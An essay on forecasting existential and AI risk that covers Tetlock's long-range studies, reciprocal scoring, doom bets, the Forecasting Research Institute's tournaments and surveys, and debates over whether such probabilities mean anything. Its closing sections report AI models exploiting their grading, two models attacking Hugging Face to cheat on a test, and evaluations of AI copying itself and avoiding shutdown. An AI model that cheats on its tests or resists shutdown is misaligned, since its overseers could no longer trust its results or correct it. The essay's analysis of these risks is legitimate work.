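Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has been scoring experts' forecasts since the 1980s. He found that many forecasts are too loosely worded to score. *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a 1951 report in which American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. In *Bringing probability judgments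 into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017), Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic favour tournaments partly because contestants have to replace such "vague verbiage" with numbers.

Old long-range forecasts often have the same fault. *How feasible is long range forecasting* describes how Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been. He learned little, because most were imprecise and few gave a degree of confidence. Some were precise enough to check. The examples published by the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, include a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

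Tetlock already had some better material. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

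On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat a simple rule that no country's nuclear status would change. Expertise didn't help on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors there also grew 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

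Tetlock's earlier work presented no data on forecasts beyond a few years, though people often cite it as proof that such forecasting is futile. The new results suggest that forecasters can have some skill even 25 years ahead on some subjects. The evidence is weak, since only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered in a hurry. Tetlock and his colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, such as borders. A singularity would be a fast change in nearly everything, so skill at forecasting borders may not carry over.

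People also make mistakes when they combine yearly risks over long horizons. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Two people who agree on the yearly risk can therefore give very different answers for the century.

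### Guessing other people's guesses

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the answer. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay those who best predict the other group's median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this might work because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim at the truth, their best guess at what the others will say is their own best estimate of the truth.

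Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could make no effort and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, so the prize alone doesn't favour the careful one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that careful work would lead them to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win. The method therefore depends on having enough people who, like Anna, do the work regardless of what the others do.

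Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some competed for a prize for accuracy, and others for a prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

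This is encouraging, but the people in the experiment were trying to match a panel of better forecasters rather than guess one another's guesses. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this makes the experiment closer to a different method. It is still unclear whether reciprocal scoring works as well in other settings.

In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't talk to each other, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They had given roughly a one in four chance of a figure that high. Still, the result shows that two teams can agree and err in the same direction, because they read the same news and have similar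 habits of thought. The death count revealed this error, but if both teams underestimated the risk of extinction, we might never find out, or find out only as it happened.

The choice of panel also matters a lot. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes the risk of extinction is 6% but expects the panel to say 1% will score best by writing 1%, so their answer would reveal the panel's opinion instead of their own.

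### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is for the person who doubts the disaster to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

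Yudkowsky can therefore enjoy his winnings while there is still something to spend them on. He gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so at first sight the bet is good for him only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan, and its value depends on the interest rate. If r is the yearly rate after inflation and p is the chance of doom, Yudkowsky breaks even when

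100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p).

At a rate of 2%, p is about 35%. At 5% it is about 6%, and at 5.5% it is zero. Someone who could reliably earn more than 5.5% a year after inflation should accept Yudkowsky's side even if he thought the world was perfectly safe. So we can infer little about either man's beliefs from the bet unless we know what else he could have done with the money.

Larger bets of this kind are hard to arrange. An optimist who hands over $100,000 will want security for the $200,000 repayment. If the pessimist locks up that much, he has less to spend before the end of the world than if he hadn't bet at all. Caplan had to trust Yudkowsky to repay him, which is easier when only $100 is at stake.

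### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies questions like these. Between June and October 2022, it held a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. Participants forecast privately, then worked in teams, where they had incentives to write arguments that would persuade the others.

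According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other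 people were. This pattern fits the explanation that they were looking for support for their views, but it also fits the view that AI will be safe until it becomes powerful, so it can't show that they were wrong.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

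| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts came closer on every test. Their 8.6% for the Olympiad was about what Christiano had given when he bet against Yudkowsky. Together, the four results favour the experts by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent results would give, because the same advances in language models produced all four.

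The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while climate experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology.

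Accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it gives little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants held neither the most alarming nor the most reassuring views. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. Those rules do well over three years because most things don't change much in that time, but they would be poor at predicting a singularity.

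### Looking for an early answer that matters

Since most early questions reveal so little about 2100, researchers have tried to find ones that reveal more. They ask a forecaster how likely an early event is, and what the long-run risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. In an example from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), someone who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance thinks of an event that has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they should, because a forecaster who expected to have a higher estimate in 2030 should already have raised it.

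The researchers rate questions like this as only 5–10% as informative as asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, even though such a question can move somebody's estimate from 25% to 6.2%.

They developed the method with 22 people in April and May 2023, soon after the tournament. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so it is unlikely that they disagreed only because they hadn't listened. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

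One of the best early questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments had, and worried participants said several more years without one would reassure them. Even so, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

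Some popular topics were less useful, because neither side could learn much about the risk of catastrophe from progress on many AI abilities or from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years. So a sceptic who was badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could keep the same estimate of that risk without being inconsistent.

The two sides were closer than they appear from the headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

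The wording of the question also contributed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), thought the emphasis on extinction could mislead readers. He considered extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. A forecaster can give "AI takes control for ever" a high probability and "AI kills everybody" a low one, and readers who hear only the second number will think the forecaster isn't worried about AI.

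### The timelines of June 2026

Events seem to have changed people's minds more than arguments did. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a set of their answers from April and May. One question was about AGI, defined as AI that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

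The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Newspapers are likely to report these years without that assumption. Combining the two expert medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s.

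The survey also included a question that comes close to making the singularity measurable. Experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Superforecasters had raised their expected score for AI by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as experts.

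One of the survey's forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

The panel itself decides whether AGI has arrived, so its members are partly forecasting their own future opinions. This avoids the need for a test that covers every occupation. As in reciprocal scoring, other forecasters' judgement replaces the missing answer, and this creates the same weakness. The panel could be slow to admit that AGI exists, or quick to announce it, and every member who foresaw this would be marked right.

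### Do the numbers deserve any weight?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, think governments should ignore such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three things that could justify one:

- A reference class, meaning a set of similar cases to count. An insurer can count crashes among similar drivers, but nobody has a list of civilisations that built superintelligence.
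- A theory precise enough to calculate from. Astronomers can work out the path of an asteroid, but there is no comparable theory of AI and society.
- A record of success by the person who gives the number. Good forecasters have such records, but on much more common kinds of event.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that without any of these, a probability is a guess that looks like a measurement. They call it speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

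Their point about records is stronger than it may seem, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate small risks. A forecaster could overstate every rare danger a hundredfold and still finish near the top of a tournament. If an event has a 0.01% chance and the forecaster says 1%, the error adds an average of (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to their Brier score. Saying 60% for an event with a 50% chance adds about 0.01, a hundred times as much.

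A large enough set of rare events would reveal bad forecasts. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, we would have good reason to doubt the forecasts, because if they were right, there was only about a 5% chance that none of the disasters would happen. Tetlock's tournaments could include 300 such questions. But someone who forecasts pandemics and dam failures well might not be reliable about superintelligence, and nobody can collect 300 cases of superintelligence to check.

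*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts make forecasters accountable, because we can record who is repeatedly right about AI's progress. That holds for progress, where the experts' 2022 forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but much less for extinction, because accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to people's views of the risk.

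A better reply is that nobody can avoid making some estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on AI development and think such limits could increase the danger. But if nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but a government that adopted only those policies would be acting as if the risk were negligible.

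The exact probability matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the measure. The measure is then worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both higher, so both groups should favour it. If the catastrophe were only 100 times as bad as the cost, the threshold would be 2%, and only the AI experts should favour the measure. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that 1% and 25% chances of losing most of humanity called for the same response, because both were "too damn high".

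Forecasters can also express ignorance without giving up numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three unknown sides. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A single figure such as 40% would hide that most of the uncertainty comes from the three unknown sides and could disappear if somebody looked at them. A forecaster could give a range for AI catastrophe in the same way. Wide ranges are honest, but they are also harder to refute, and a range from 0% to 100% would be empty because it excludes nothing.

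### "We can't know" and what to do about it

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen drew a hopeful conclusion from the failure of prediction. His argument, published on his blog Marginal Revolution, can be set out like this:

1. AI is a change as basic as the printing press, and nobody who saw the first printed books could have foreseen what they would lead to.
2. Every detailed story about where AI will lead is therefore improbable, including the one in which it kills everyone.
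3. Earlier generations accepted changes of this kind, and we are better off because they did.
4. If the United States holds back, China and others may not.
5. So we should press on.

Scott Alexander replied within days on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone argues that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, but this wouldn't be a reason to relax.

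Alexander is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. Extinction is only one outcome, but many different stories could end in it, and their combined probability can be large even if each is improbable. In the same way, a drunk driver can be likely to crash even though any particular way of crashing is unlikely.

Cowen's argument has two more premises, though, and Alexander's label is unfair to them. Step 3 appeals to experience with earlier technologies, and saying that AI will probably turn out like printing means choosing a reference class. Step 4 is about what rival governments will do, and the claim that China will continue if America stops is a conditional forecast. Both are good kinds of reason, but they are also predictions, so Cowen can use them to argue for pressing on only if the future is less uncertain than step 1 implies.

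Unpredictability alone doesn't show that we must stop building superintelligence, either. Stopping might not be safer, because a world without superintelligence might suffer a pandemic or a war that it could have prevented. If the chance of disaster could be anything from 0% to 100%, it could be above or below whatever threshold would justify stopping. A decision therefore requires some claim about the odds. People who worry about superintelligence usually make one, arguing that a powerful machine's goals can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right, or that companies are racing. Those claims can be false, so they are worth arguing about.

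Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, made a claim of this sort in November 2026. Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

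This forecast has a deadline, November 2029, and a mechanism that people can investigate sooner, but it doesn't give a probability. In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a deadline, but it isn't clear how far "high" is from that. If he meant 20%, three years without the event would favour someone who thought the risk was almost zero by only 1.25 to 1. If he meant 80%, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. Kent's analysts gave the same range, 20% to 80%, for "serious possibility".

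"Takeover" needs a definition too. Even if people survived a takeover to score the forecast, they might not agree that it had happened, especially if the machines worked through human officials. One possible test is whether governments could still shut down the largest AI systems if they decided to.

Evidence could arrive well before the deadline. Christiano's case would strengthen if more capable models cheated on their tests more often and hid it better, or if METR found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test did what he describes, though people who think such faults are easy to correct also expect some. His case would weaken if cheating grew rarer with each generation, including when models had no reason to think anyone was checking, or if AI stopped improving at AI research. If governments halted the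 training of more powerful models in 2027, a peaceful 2029 would be weak evidence about whether he had been right.
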